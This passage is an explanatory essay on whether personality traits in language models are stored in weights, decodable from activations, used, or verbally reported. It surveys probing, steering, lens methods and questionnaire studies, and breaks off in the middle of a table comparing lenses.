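# Retrievability, verbal report and internal storage of traits in language models

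## What it means for a trait to be stored, retrievable or reported

People often describe large language models, which are programs that continue text, in terms of personality. They call one model honest and another sycophantic, or say that a character the model plays is anxious. A trait is a lasting characteristic, and a trait word, such as "honest" or "anxious", names one. Researchers look for traits in what a model writes, including its answers to questions about itself, and in the numbers it computes while producing those answers. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. A model may carry information about anxiety without ever producing the word "anxious", or behave anxiously without containing anything that represents anxiety.

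An experiment on pain shows how much a model's verbal report can differ from its internal state. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a "pain direction" to the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. This direction is a pattern of internal numbers that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and similar states. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% under a sadness direction. In separate trials, the model did a neutral task under the pain direction and then chose from five answers, including pain, to report what, if anything, had changed. It named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Yet a simple classifier, using the model's internal numbers at the point where the report begins, distinguished pain from sadness with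 98% to 100% accuracy across the models that Ferrara tested. Pain here is a temporary state induced by the experimenter, so the results are only indirect evidence about lasting traits.

### From activations to words

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it, the stream at first encodes little more than the identity of the current token. Each layer then reads from the stream and adds its result to it, and some layers bring in information from earlier positions. An activation is the vector's value at one layer and one position.

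After the last layer the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each row is that token's output direction. The product of the row u with the activation h is the token's score, or logit:

z = u · h

The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

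p(word) = exp(z of that word) / sum of exp(z) over all words

Because of the division, a word's probability depends on every other word's logit as well as its own.

Research on traits often uses four tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "trait present", from activations. A lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary words. A recent version, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), scores each word by the activation's average effect on the chance that the model produces it now or later. Steering adds a direction to the activations to see what changes in the output, as Ferrara did with a pain direction. Ablation removes a direction for the same purpose.

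### Five claims

Suppose a story describes a woman named Mara who quits jobs and books flights on a whim. Someone who asserts that a language model "has" Mara's impulsiveness may mean any of five things:

1. The model says the trait word. "Impulsive" turns up in its output.
2. The model answers correctly when asked. Given the question whether Mara plans ahead, it answers no.
3. The information is decodable. Some reader, such as a probe, can recover Mara's impulsiveness from the activations, whether or not the model does anything with it.
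4. The model uses the information. Changing it inside the model changes what the model writes about Mara.
5. The weights hold the information. The weights are the numbers that training fixed, and they stay the same from one text to the next.

A model can produce a trait word for reasons unrelated to the trait, so producing the word is not the same as answering correctly. When Ferrara left the pain direction switched on at high strength during the question, the replies sometimes mentioned pain. But the same steered model named pain about as often when it judged the tone of a neutral passage presented as someone else's writing. The steering affected whatever the model wrote, so these mentions of pain don't count as reports about itself.

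In the photograph case, information can be decoded from the model even though the model doesn't answer correctly. Decodability also matters when a model fails to report an intervention, because that failure is informative only if the intervention left a readable trace. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which set out the framework that Ferrara later applied to pain, therefore excludes from its main analysis any place in the network where a probe does no better than chance. On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached an accuracy of 0.958, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

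Claiming that a model uses a representation is stronger than claiming that the representation can be decoded, and testing it requires an intervention. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout whatever the task. When the experimenters swapped the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified the passage's language as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The decoded representation affected only some of the model's outputs, so a claim that the model uses it needs to specify the task.

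The same work contains the converse case. When asked for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model supplied one ("unacceptable"), but neither "adjective" nor its abbreviation appeared in the lens readout. A property can therefore guide a model's output without its name appearing in the readout, and there is no obvious reason why this would be different for a trait such as "impulsive".

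Information stored in a model's weights lasts beyond a single conversation. If a prompt instructs a model to play an impulsive assistant, the instruction changes the activations in that conversation but not the weights. If a developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on impulsive replies, the change persists in the weights and can show up in conversations that never mention it. The model may still be unable to describe what it has acquired. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) distinguishes methods that assume a fine-tuned model knows its hidden information from methods that train or steer the model to state its acquired behaviour without assuming this.

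### Whose trait it is

Each of the five claims must also specify whose trait it is. The trait may belong to the model itself, as a tendency that appears across many conversations, to a persona the model adopts, such as a nervous customer in a role-play, or to a person in the text, like Mara. Tracking the traits of all three should help a language model, because it is easier to predict what someone will say next with some idea of what that person is like. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the view that models infer and simulate agents instead of merely continuing surface text.

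A probe can therefore correctly read a trait and still mislead researchers about whose trait it is. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that activations carry a model's estimate of the average IQ of people in a given occupation, which is information about those people, not about the model's own intelligence.

It is also disputed whose pain the pain direction represents. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who first reported the direction, held that it responds to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering that a user describes. Ferrara's measurements support this in some early and middle layers, most clearly in Qwen2.5-32B, but contradict it in the late layers, so the answer may depend on the layer.

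### A two-number example

In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, information about a trait can be perfectly readable without affecting the trait word's score. The activation is (+2, 0.1) when the text describes an impulsive person and (−2, 0.1) when it describes a cautious one. The output direction of the word "impulsive" is (0, 1), and a probe reads along the direction (1, 0).

The word's logit is 0.1 in both cases (0 × 2 + 1 × 0.1 and 0 × (−2) + 1 × 0.1), so the logit alone doesn't reveal the trait. The probe's reading is +2 in the first case and −2 in the second, so a threshold at zero separates the two without error.

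If the toy has a second word, "leapt", with the output direction (1, 0), that word's logit is +2 for the impulsive person and −2 for the cautious one. In a vocabulary of just these two words, softmax gives "leapt" a probability of about 87% in the first case and 11% in the second. The toy now writes in line with the trait but still has no tendency to name it. The probability of "impulsive" is 13% when the trait is present and 89% when it is absent. Its logit is the same in both cases, but its probability is lower when the trait is present because the logit of "leapt" is higher.

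The toy example leaves out the later layers. Suppose the activations come from the middle of a network, and a later layer adds the first number to the second. The pairs become (+2, 2.1) and (−2, −1.9), and the same word direction now gives scores of 2.1 and −1.9.

| Reading | Trait present | Trait absent |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, at the middle layer | +2 | −2 |
| Trait word's logit direction, at the middle layer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
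| Trait word's logit direction, after the later layer | 2.1 | −1.9 |

A flat word score in the middle of a network is therefore weak evidence about what the model will say. Later layers might copy the information to a later token position, where an answer begins, or erase it. Neither can happen after the last layer, because only the unembedding remains. Ferrara's results at that layer resemble the toy example. A probe at the report position still identified which direction had been added, with 99.5% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and 84% in Qwen2.5-7B, but the output did not favour the answer "pain".

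The example also assumes that the trait lies along one straight line. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that some features of language models are not one-dimensional. If "present" corresponded to either +2 or −2 on the first axis and "absent" to 0, no single threshold on that number would separate them, though a threshold on its square would. A probe can also seem to detect a trait that isn't there if it is trained on too few examples. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and a probe with that many weights can often split a small set of examples by accident, so its accuracy is evidence of the trait only when measured on examples it did not train on.

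### Available and accessible

Psychologists studying human memory faced a version of this problem decades earlier. When someone fails to recall a word from a list, they may have lost the memory, or they may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called information available if it is still in the memory store and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test.

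Their experiment used the records of 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The students heard lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped under category names such as "weapons" or "crimes". Half of the students then wrote down the words they could remember on blank numbered lines. The other half did the same on sheets with the category names printed on them. Everything before recall was the same for both halves, so any difference had to come from retrieval. The students with category names recalled more words from all nine lists, though for one short list the difference was too small to be reliable. The largest gain, 126%, was for the 48-word list in which each word had its own category. When the students without category names took a second test with the names provided, their scores rose on every list except that short one.

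The cues might only have helped the students guess. To check, Tulving and Pearlstone took a list on which cues had helped only a little. Students with cues wrote an average of 3.1 more words than students without them. Based on how often people name each word when given its category, guessing should have made about 0.16 of those extra words correct. Students with cues actually wrote 1.7 more correct words. Later psychologists kept the distinction. Koriat (2000) illustrates it with an acquaintance's name that we can't recall now but remember another day, or recognize at once among alternatives.

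For a language model, the prompt serves as the cue. Retrievability depends on both the model and the prompt, so a trait that one prompt fails to retrieve may be retrievable with another. The check on guessing is needed here too, because a question that lists the possible traits gives away part of the answer. Tulving and Pearlstone knew what the students had taken in, because they had played them every word. But nobody has such a record for most traits that people attribute to a model, so a failure to retrieve one may mean that it was never stored.

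### Acting on a trait that nothing inside states

The classic case of behaviour without a matching representation is a chess program described in Dennett (1977), *Critical Notice of J. Fodor, The Language of Thought*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1981) as "A Cure for the Common Code?". A designer of a rival program complained that this one "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful to opponents, who could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early", and the tendency emerged from the rest of its workings.

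Dennett argued against the view that every belief must exist as an inner sentence. He described a program as a complicated specification of dispositions, meaning what the system would do under which conditions, and pointed out that two programs with quite different internal workings can specify the same dispositions. If so, we cannot tell from behaviour alone how a system works internally.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, pressed harder on how the queen gets out. He first noted that reading the program text is not enough, because a program might build the goal while it runs. A rule to deploy the highest-rated piece would construct the goal "deploy the queen" whenever the queen happened to be that piece. Setting this case aside as uninteresting, he described several others in which no such goal ever exists:

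- The order of operations may do the work. A program that considers its weaker pieces first, and scores moves by how aggressive they are, will reject most opening moves and reach the queen too soon.
- The opponent may do it. A program with poor tactics for holding the centre can find that only the queen will protect its knights, so that good opponents draw her out.
- The program may execute an instruction to deploy the queen early without representing that instruction to itself. Cummins compared this with a rubber band, which stretches when pulled and holds no rule about stretching.

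Cummins accepted that such a system in some sense contains information about early queen moves. Unlike Dennett, he resisted calling this information a belief, because the system cannot reason from it or revise it in light of evidence.

The parallel with traits is fairly direct. A model may seem impulsive because it tends to commit to the first plausible answer, or because users keep pushing it for quick replies. Neither case requires an "impulsiveness" direction that a probe could find or ablation could remove. The tendency's persistence across conversations shows that the weights help produce it, but not that they contain a representation of it.

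### Stored or computed

Dennett's essay also raises the question of when information comes into being. He supposed that his readers all believed that wild zebras do not wear overcoats, though the thought had never occurred to them. It is implausible that any of them had stored this belief. People seem to work it out from other things they know when the question arises.

Linguists draw the same contrast for phrases. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) describes computation as applying general knowledge to produce something new, as when a child who learns the invented word "wug" says "wugs", and storage as retrieving a whole item, such as the phrase "I don't know". To look for storage in language models, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the internal representation of "up" as an ordinary preposition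 and applied it to phrases such as "pick up". In all four text models, the more frequent the phrase, the less its "up" resembled the preposition. This fits the idea that models store common phrases whole, but the evidence is indirect because a model could also adjust the representation of "up" to its surroundings each time without retrieving a stored unit.

A correct answer about a trait is ambiguous in the same way. A model that calls Hamlet indecisive may be retrieving a judgement that occurs many times in its training text. Mara exists only in the story, so if the model calls her impulsive, it must have worked this out from the story. In her case, the weights hold a general ability to infer character from behaviour.

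Asking a model about a trait may prompt it to compute the trait in a form it can report. In another experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width and broke them at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens readout. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions in the prompt. Replacing the internal representations of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but didn't move the line breaks. The model used the line length in both tasks, but put it into a nameable form only when the task required it.

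A researcher who asks about a trait and then finds the trait word in the activations may likewise have found something the question produced. Most language models process text from left to right, so activations at positions before the question cannot depend on it. A probe that reads Mara's impulsiveness at those positions is reading something the model computed independently of the question.

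## What trait-word scores and self-ratings measure

Looking for a trait in a model's output is easy because it requires no access to the model's activations. Researchers use four measures: the probability of a trait word at a fixed point in a prompt, the number of trait words in sampled text, answers to a questionnaire, and self-ratings on a numerical scale. All four measure how readily a particular prompt retrieves the trait, but they are also affected by unrelated factors, such as how common a word is or the order of the answer options.

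### The probability of a trait word

One procedure stops a prompt where a trait word should come next and records the probability of each candidate. In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) gave models a personal story and ended the prompt with "A single adjective that describes the personality of the author is" and an opening quotation mark. The trait here belongs to a person in the text, the story's author.

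Many adjectives consist of several tokens. The probability of the whole word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so their logarithms add up:

log p(word) = log p(piece 1, given the prompt) + log p(piece 2, given the prompt and piece 1) + …

For example, the tokenizer for the open-weight Llama 3 models splits "sophisticated" into four pieces. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so each extra piece can only lower the score.

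A word's score also depends heavily on how often people use it. Averaged over the stories, Llama-3.1-70B gave "introverted" a log-probability of −5.7 (about 1 in 300) and "unenvious" one of −20.0 (about 1 in 485 million). Hardly anyone describes a person as unenvious, so the gap mostly reflects ordinary usage and is no sign that the authors were envious. It is safer to compare the same word's scores across stories. If "unenvious" scores −18 after one story, it is more likely there than on average, although the model will still practically never write it.

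### When synonyms share the probability

Suppose a model reads a story about a thoughtful nurse and must then describe the nurse with one adjective. It gives "quiet" a probability of 25%, "kind" 20%, "caring" 18% and "warm" 17%. The last three words mean roughly the same thing and together have a probability of 55%, but a researcher who looks only at the top word will conclude that the model mainly describes the nurse as quiet.

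To combine the scores for "kind", "caring" and "warm", the researcher has to add their probabilities, not their log-probabilities. The combined score is log(0.20 + 0.18 + 0.17), or −0.60. Adding the log-probabilities (−1.61, −1.71 and −1.77) gives −5.10, the logarithm of 0.6%, which is the chance of drawing the three words in that order in three separate attempts. The more synonyms there are, the more misleading their individual scores become. Twenty words at 3% each total 60%, though none would stand out alone.

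The answers must also be mutually exclusive for their probabilities to be added. If "kind" is the first token of "kind-hearted", the probability of "kind" already includes that of "kind-hearted", and adding the two counts the longer word twice. Scoring each word together with its closing quotation mark avoids this. The sum can still include only the words the researcher thought of. For example, Suh and colleagues scored a hundred adjectives, including "kind" and "warm" but not "caring".

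### Five factors in a table of adjectives

In 2024, Suh and colleagues tested whether the Big Five, a well-known model of human personality, would emerge from these scores. The model describes personality along five dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. It grew out of the lexical hypothesis, which holds that languages develop words for the personality differences that matter most. Psychologists had found the dimensions by analysing which adjectives people tend to apply together, and Suh and colleagues did the same with the log-probabilities of language models.

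Their table had 208 rows, one per story, and 100 columns, one per adjective. After centring the scores to remove differences in how common the words were, they applied singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table X as a product of three simpler ones:

X = U Σ Vᵀ

Each column of V is a factor, a pattern of adjectives whose scores rise and fall together. U gives each story's position on each factor, and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how much of the table each factor accounts for. The five largest factors accounted for 74.3% of the variance, calculated as their share of the sum of squared singular values.

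The researchers matched these factors to the Big Five. The factor they matched to extraversion had "energetic" and "daring" at one end and "quiet" and "reserved" at the other. The sign of a story's value on this factor gave the right extraversion label for 90% of the stories, and the other four factors reached 73% to 82% on their own traits. The match was imperfect, since the two adjectives with the most extreme values on the extraversion factor were "careless" and "introspective". A regression trained on the adjective scores did better on unseen stories, averaging 91% with Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 87% for a classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on the labels.

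However, the five dimensions were already present in the materials. GPT-4 had written the stories from 32 profiles, one for each combination of high and low on the Big Five traits, and the adjectives came from a list that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg compiled in 1992 as markers of the same traits. The analysis is therefore weak evidence that models would arrive at five dimensions from ordinary text. It does show that the models could infer an author's character from behaviour, since GPT-4 had been told not to mention the traits and a filter had removed stories that contained trait words.

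The result supports a modest claim about storage. The models compute word scores from their last-layer activations, so those activations must have carried information about the authors. But the factors don't show that a model computes extraversion as a separate quantity. If "kind" and "warm" have similar output directions, their scores will move together even when activations vary at random. Because the authors were invented, the weights needed to hold only a general ability to infer character, as with Mara's impulsiveness. The study did not measure the models' own traits.

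### No trait word in 300 samples

A score at one position misses trait words that would come later in a reply. Sampling replies and counting the trait words catches these, but it gives poor estimates for words that rarely appear.

Suppose a researcher draws 300 independent replies and never finds "impulsive". If the model uses the word in a fraction p of its replies, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is about 4.9%. A true rate of 1% would therefore produce an empty count about one time in twenty, which is roughly where researchers usually draw the line. The general formula comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the solution is approximately

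p = 3/n

If 300 samples contain no mention of a trait, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the rate of mentions is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A 1% rate would still allow 10,000 mentions in a million conversations, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 samples with no mentions. Ferrara counted no pain reports in 2,880 trials, which gives a limit of about 0.1% if those trials were independent.

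Samples can fail to be independent without anyone noticing. A model that always picks its most probable token will give the same reply 300 times, which counts as one observation. Replies drawn from a handful of conversations also resemble one another. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the researcher sampled from. For a word at a known position, the log-probability is far more sensitive than sampling. No feasible number of samples would distinguish the probability of "unenvious", 1 in 485 million, from zero.

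Counts can mislead in the other direction as well. "She was never impulsive" contains the trait word, and soup can be warm.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

A personality questionnaire presents statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" and asks for a rating of each, often from 1 to 5. Researchers average the ratings of the statements about each trait. The ratings are about the model itself, or about a persona if the prompt assigns one. Unlike a trait word in a story, a self-rating also implies a prediction: a model that rates itself cautious should act cautiously.

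Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this prediction. They gave models a standard Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which is the ability to control one's own conduct. Models trained to follow instructions answered more consistently than the untrained versions on five of the six traits. Han and colleagues then gave twelve instruction-trained models several behavioural tasks, with 27 runs per condition:

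- For risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would cost it points.
- For social bias, it paired the names of social groups with good or bad words.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and stated its confidence twice. The researchers compared its confidence with its accuracy, and the two confidence ratings with each other.
- For sycophancy, it answered moral dilemmas alone and again after a user had stated the opposite opinion.

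Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. For one model, Qwen3-235B, 82% of the associations went in the expected direction. Prompting a model to adopt an agreeable persona greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had little or no effect on its sycophancy.

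The questionnaires could explain part of the failure, since even in people the correlation between a Big Five trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. In a follow-up study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the same group (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore added questions about specific intentions, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" in the card game. They tested eleven models, with the questions and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The table gives the average correlation between self-report and behaviour within each model.

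| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Leaving out implicit bias, the average correlation within one conversation was 0.40, which is in the range found for people's intentions. Across separate conversations, nine of the eleven models no longer showed a positive association overall. The Big Five scores predicted nothing in either arrangement. The sycophancy result may explain why the association weakened across conversations. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02), so a self-report that was still in the conversation seems to have influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. For implicit bias, the correlations were negative, meaning that models that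 said more strongly that they intended to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Their self-reports were therefore informative about their behaviour, but misleading if taken literally.

Human vocabulary may also fail to describe how language models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with 300 statements about tendencies such as excessive refusal and unrequested detail. The gap between self-report and behaviour persisted, and verbosity was the only factor on which the two agreed.

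Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, compared questionnaires with a measure closer to everyday use. They used 520 prewritten replies to 104 real queries from chatbot logs and advice forums. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how similar these replies were to their own thinking and filled in questionnaires, and the results linked many of the replies to particular traits or values. Song and colleagues scored a model on a trait by averaging the log-probabilities it gave to the replies linked with that trait.

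For eight open-weight models, the researchers ranked the Big Five traits by each method and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Two questionnaires agreed with each other at 0.77 on average, but the reply scores agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.11. The models also gave similar answers to questionnaire items about the same trait, but the scores for replies linked to the same trait varied about as much as if the researchers had grouped the replies at random.

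Song and colleagues attribute the questionnaires' consistency to items that obviously concern a particular trait, so that a model can give matching answers without having any stable trait. This is plausible, but their conclusion that reply probabilities are more reliable is harder to accept. The probability of a whole reply depends on its length and exact wording, and it is split among paraphrases, just as a word's is split among synonyms. The near-random grouping could therefore mean that the models have no stable traits, or that the scores are too noisy to show them. To check that the prewritten replies were plausible, the researchers ranked the five for each query by probability alongside ten that the model wrote itself. The best prewritten reply typically came fourth, but this doesn't rule out noise from wording.

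These mismatches show that a questionnaire score is poor evidence of how a model will behave. None of these studies examined the models' activations or weights, so the mismatches don't establish what those contain.

### Comparing ratings with internal states

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared self-ratings with internal probes in eight open-weight models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations on set topics, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Sixty topics were everyday ones, such as repairing a tap, and the researchers wrote the other forty to bring out particular states.

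They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They trained a probe for each of 32 combinations of model and state, using replies the model had written under opposite instructions, for example to be happy or sad. After every turn, they asked the model to rate how happy (or interested, focused or impulsive) it was "right now", from 0 to 9, and to reply with only the number. They then deleted the question and the answer, so later turns were unaffected.

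The rating was the expected digit. If p(i) is the probability of the digit i, rescaled so that the ten digits sum to one, the rating is

r = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 9 × p(9)

A model that gives 70% probability to 5 and 30% to 6 has an average rating of 5.3, although its most probable answer is 5. The average preserves small differences that a single digit would hide, and in this study it tracked the probes better than the written digit did for three of the four states. But it doesn't show how the probability is spread, so a model split evenly between 2 and 8 gets the same rating as a model that is certain of 5.

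The researchers read each probe at two main points. They averaged it over the model's last reply before the question, then read it again at the token where the model begins to answer, from which it also produces the rating.

Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the probe readings before the question fell. For impulsivity, both rose. Martorell and Bianchi then removed this drift and tested whether the ratings and the probes still varied together. Before the question, the association was positive and statistically significant in 13 of the 32 pairs, and in those pairs the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. After the question, it was positive and significant in 19 pairs, with an average of 13.6%. Both averages are inflated because they include only significant pairs, and they cover different sets of pairs. Across all 32 pairs,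 the averages were 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after it, so most of the variation in the ratings remained unexplained even at the moment of answering.

The rating question also shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with readings at the same position in the real conversation, where the model begins to answer the user's actual next message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted them by the same median amount. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking about a state disturbs it, but some of the shift may be unrelated to feelings. It may come from preparing to output a bare number, which the probe's training data of ordinary replies did not include.

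The content of the question still mattered. The happiness rating was much more strongly associated with the wellbeing probe's reading after the happiness question than with its reading after the question about length. The model may work out an answer about happiness only when asked. Alternatively, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge, the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give.

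If the wellbeing rating measures wellbeing, it should follow the wellbeing probe more closely than the other three probes. But a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 pairs, and randomly reassigning the probes gave 8 on average. In LLaMA 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with its own. A comparison that took account of the strength of the associations did find that ratings followed their own probes slightly more closely than the others. The ratings were also not specific to the model. A model's rating of itself was associated with its rating of the user almost as strongly as with its rating of "the assistant", and more strongly in the case of focus.

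None of this improved consistently with model size. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user more clearly, but their ratings didn't follow the earlier state any better. All the models had at most 27 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so models that are much larger might do better.

### Why steering moves a poor measure

Martorell and Bianchi report a result that seems to contradict the others. They steered each model along a probe's direction while it read the conversation and answered the question. The rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 pairs, by about one to two points on average, and in the opposite direction in two pairs.

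The contradiction disappears if the rating depends on the earlier state through two steps. In simplified form:

state at the answer = b × state before the question + effect of the question

rating = a × state at the answer + other influences

The earlier state then affects the rating by a × b. Steering during the answer directly changes the state at that point, so it measures only a. Steering can therefore work well even if b is close to zero and the rating contains almost no information about the earlier state.

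Martorell and Bianchi separated the two steps in LLaMA 3B by steering at different positions. Steering only the model's last reply moved the probe reading over that reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations but changed the ratings by at most 0.05 points. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. Focus was a partial exception, because steering the whole conversation before the question raised that rating by 0.81 points, compared with 2.75 for steering throughout. They ran this test on one small model, so the results are only suggestive for the other seven.

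Similar arithmetic explains how steering a trait can change its rating even when the rating mostly follows another trait's probe. Suppose the happiness rating equals 5 + 0.5 × wellbeing + 2 × interest, where the two probe readings are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Steering wellbeing from −2 to +2 raises the rating by two points. But in ordinary conversations wellbeing accounts for only 0.25 of the rating's variance of 4.25, or about 6%, and interest accounts for the rest.

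Steering can also change a rating by disrupting the model. To check for this, the researchers steered the two smallest LLaMA models with the same strength along 20 random directions for each state. The probe direction had a larger effect than all 20 in four of the eight cases. In the other four, at least some random directions moved the rating more, so a rating that moved as expected was weak evidence that the model was using the state.

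### From momentary states to lasting traits

Martorell and Bianchi measured momentary states. A model asked how impulsive it feels "right now" might give a low number and still have a lasting tendency to rush.

Their percentages therefore don't transfer to traits, because they depend on changes from turn to turn and a lasting trait should change little within a conversation. To test a trait rating, researchers need models, or versions of one model, that differ in the trait. A trait rating could also be accurate even if it had no connection with a probe reading of the last reply. The model might answer a question about its usual character from a description that it learned in training and that its weights hold, without drawing on its state in the current conversation.

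The study's controls can be used with trait self-ratings. A researcher can record a model's activations before asking whether it is impulsive. Asking about something neutral in the same format shows how much of any later change comes from the format. Asking for ratings of other traits, and of the user, shows whether the self-rating is specific to the model's impulsiveness. In 26 of the 32 pairs, the rating changed significantly between the first turn and the tenth, so a rating from a single turn may reflect a passing state rather than a trait. Averaging over many turns and conversations reduces that risk, but it can't correct a rating that consistently measures something other than the trait.

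## Reading trait words from inside the model

A lens translates an activation directly into words, without the question that a self-rating requires, so a researcher can check whether "impulsive" ranks highly while the model is still processing the text about Mara. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) differ in how they make up for the remaining layers.

### The logit lens

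The logit lens ignores the remaining layers. It treats an intermediate activation h as if it came from the last layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling, and W_U is the unembedding matrix.

The logit lens works if directions have the same meaning in the middle of the network as at the end. This is a fair assumption in late layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, but a poor one in early layers. The assumption fails in the toy model from the first section, where the middle-layer activation is (+2, 0.1) or (−2, 0.1) and the output direction of "impulsive" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives a score of 0.1 in both cases, although the final scores are 2.1 and −1.9.

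### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a constant vector b (the subscript l stands for the layer):

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l))

Training adjusts A and b until the result matches the model's actual next-token prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens a poor tool for finding traits. After "She booked another flight that morning", the next token is probably a full stop, and the lens can match that prediction without ranking "impulsive" highly.

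Tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* support this. On two sets of prompts where the next token was a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts the model was working with. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, which leaves an activation unchanged. Its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from the constant b, which is the same for every text.

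### The Jacobian lens

The same work introduced the J-lens, which measures the effect of the later layers instead of training a correction. If one number in an intermediate activation rises slightly, each number in the final activation changes by some amount. The table of all these rates of change is a matrix called the Jacobian. The J-lens uses its average:

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

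- h_l,t is the activation at layer l and token position t.
- h_final,t′ is the final activation at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words that the model may say further on.
- ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t is the Jacobian for one pair of positions in one text.
- E is the average over pairs of positions and over 1,000 text excerpts of 128 tokens each.
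- J_l is the resulting matrix. Researchers compute it once for each layer of a model and can then apply it to any text.

In practice, the Anthropic researchers measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.

Multiplying W_U by J_l gives one direction for each vocabulary token, its J-lens vector. Apart from the rescaling, a word's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation. In the toy model, the later layer keeps the first number and replaces the second with the sum of both, so J has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The J-lens vector for "impulsive" is then (1, 1), and the word's scores at the middle layer are 2.1 and −1.9, the same as its final scores. The match is exact because the toy's later layer performs the same sum every time. The effect of a real layer varies from text to text, so the average only approximates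 it.

The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from the use of the information in one text. Suppose a small push along a direction for Mara's impulsiveness has these effects:

| Text goes on to ask | Effect on "no" | Effect on "impulsive" |
|---|---|---|
| Does Mara plan ahead? | +2 | +0.5 |
| Does Mara act on a whim? | −2 | +0.5 |
| Average | 0 | +0.5 |

A Jacobian from the first text alone would suggest that the direction mainly promotes "no". Averaging cancels the effects on "no" and leaves the effect on "impulsive". With only ten excerpts, the J-lens recovered intermediate concepts better than the other two lenses, and using more excerpts brought modest gains.

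The researchers compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept that the model had to work out but that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before answering "red". The readouts at successive depths, where 0% is the first layer and 100% the last, were as follows:

| Lens | Readout |
|---|---|
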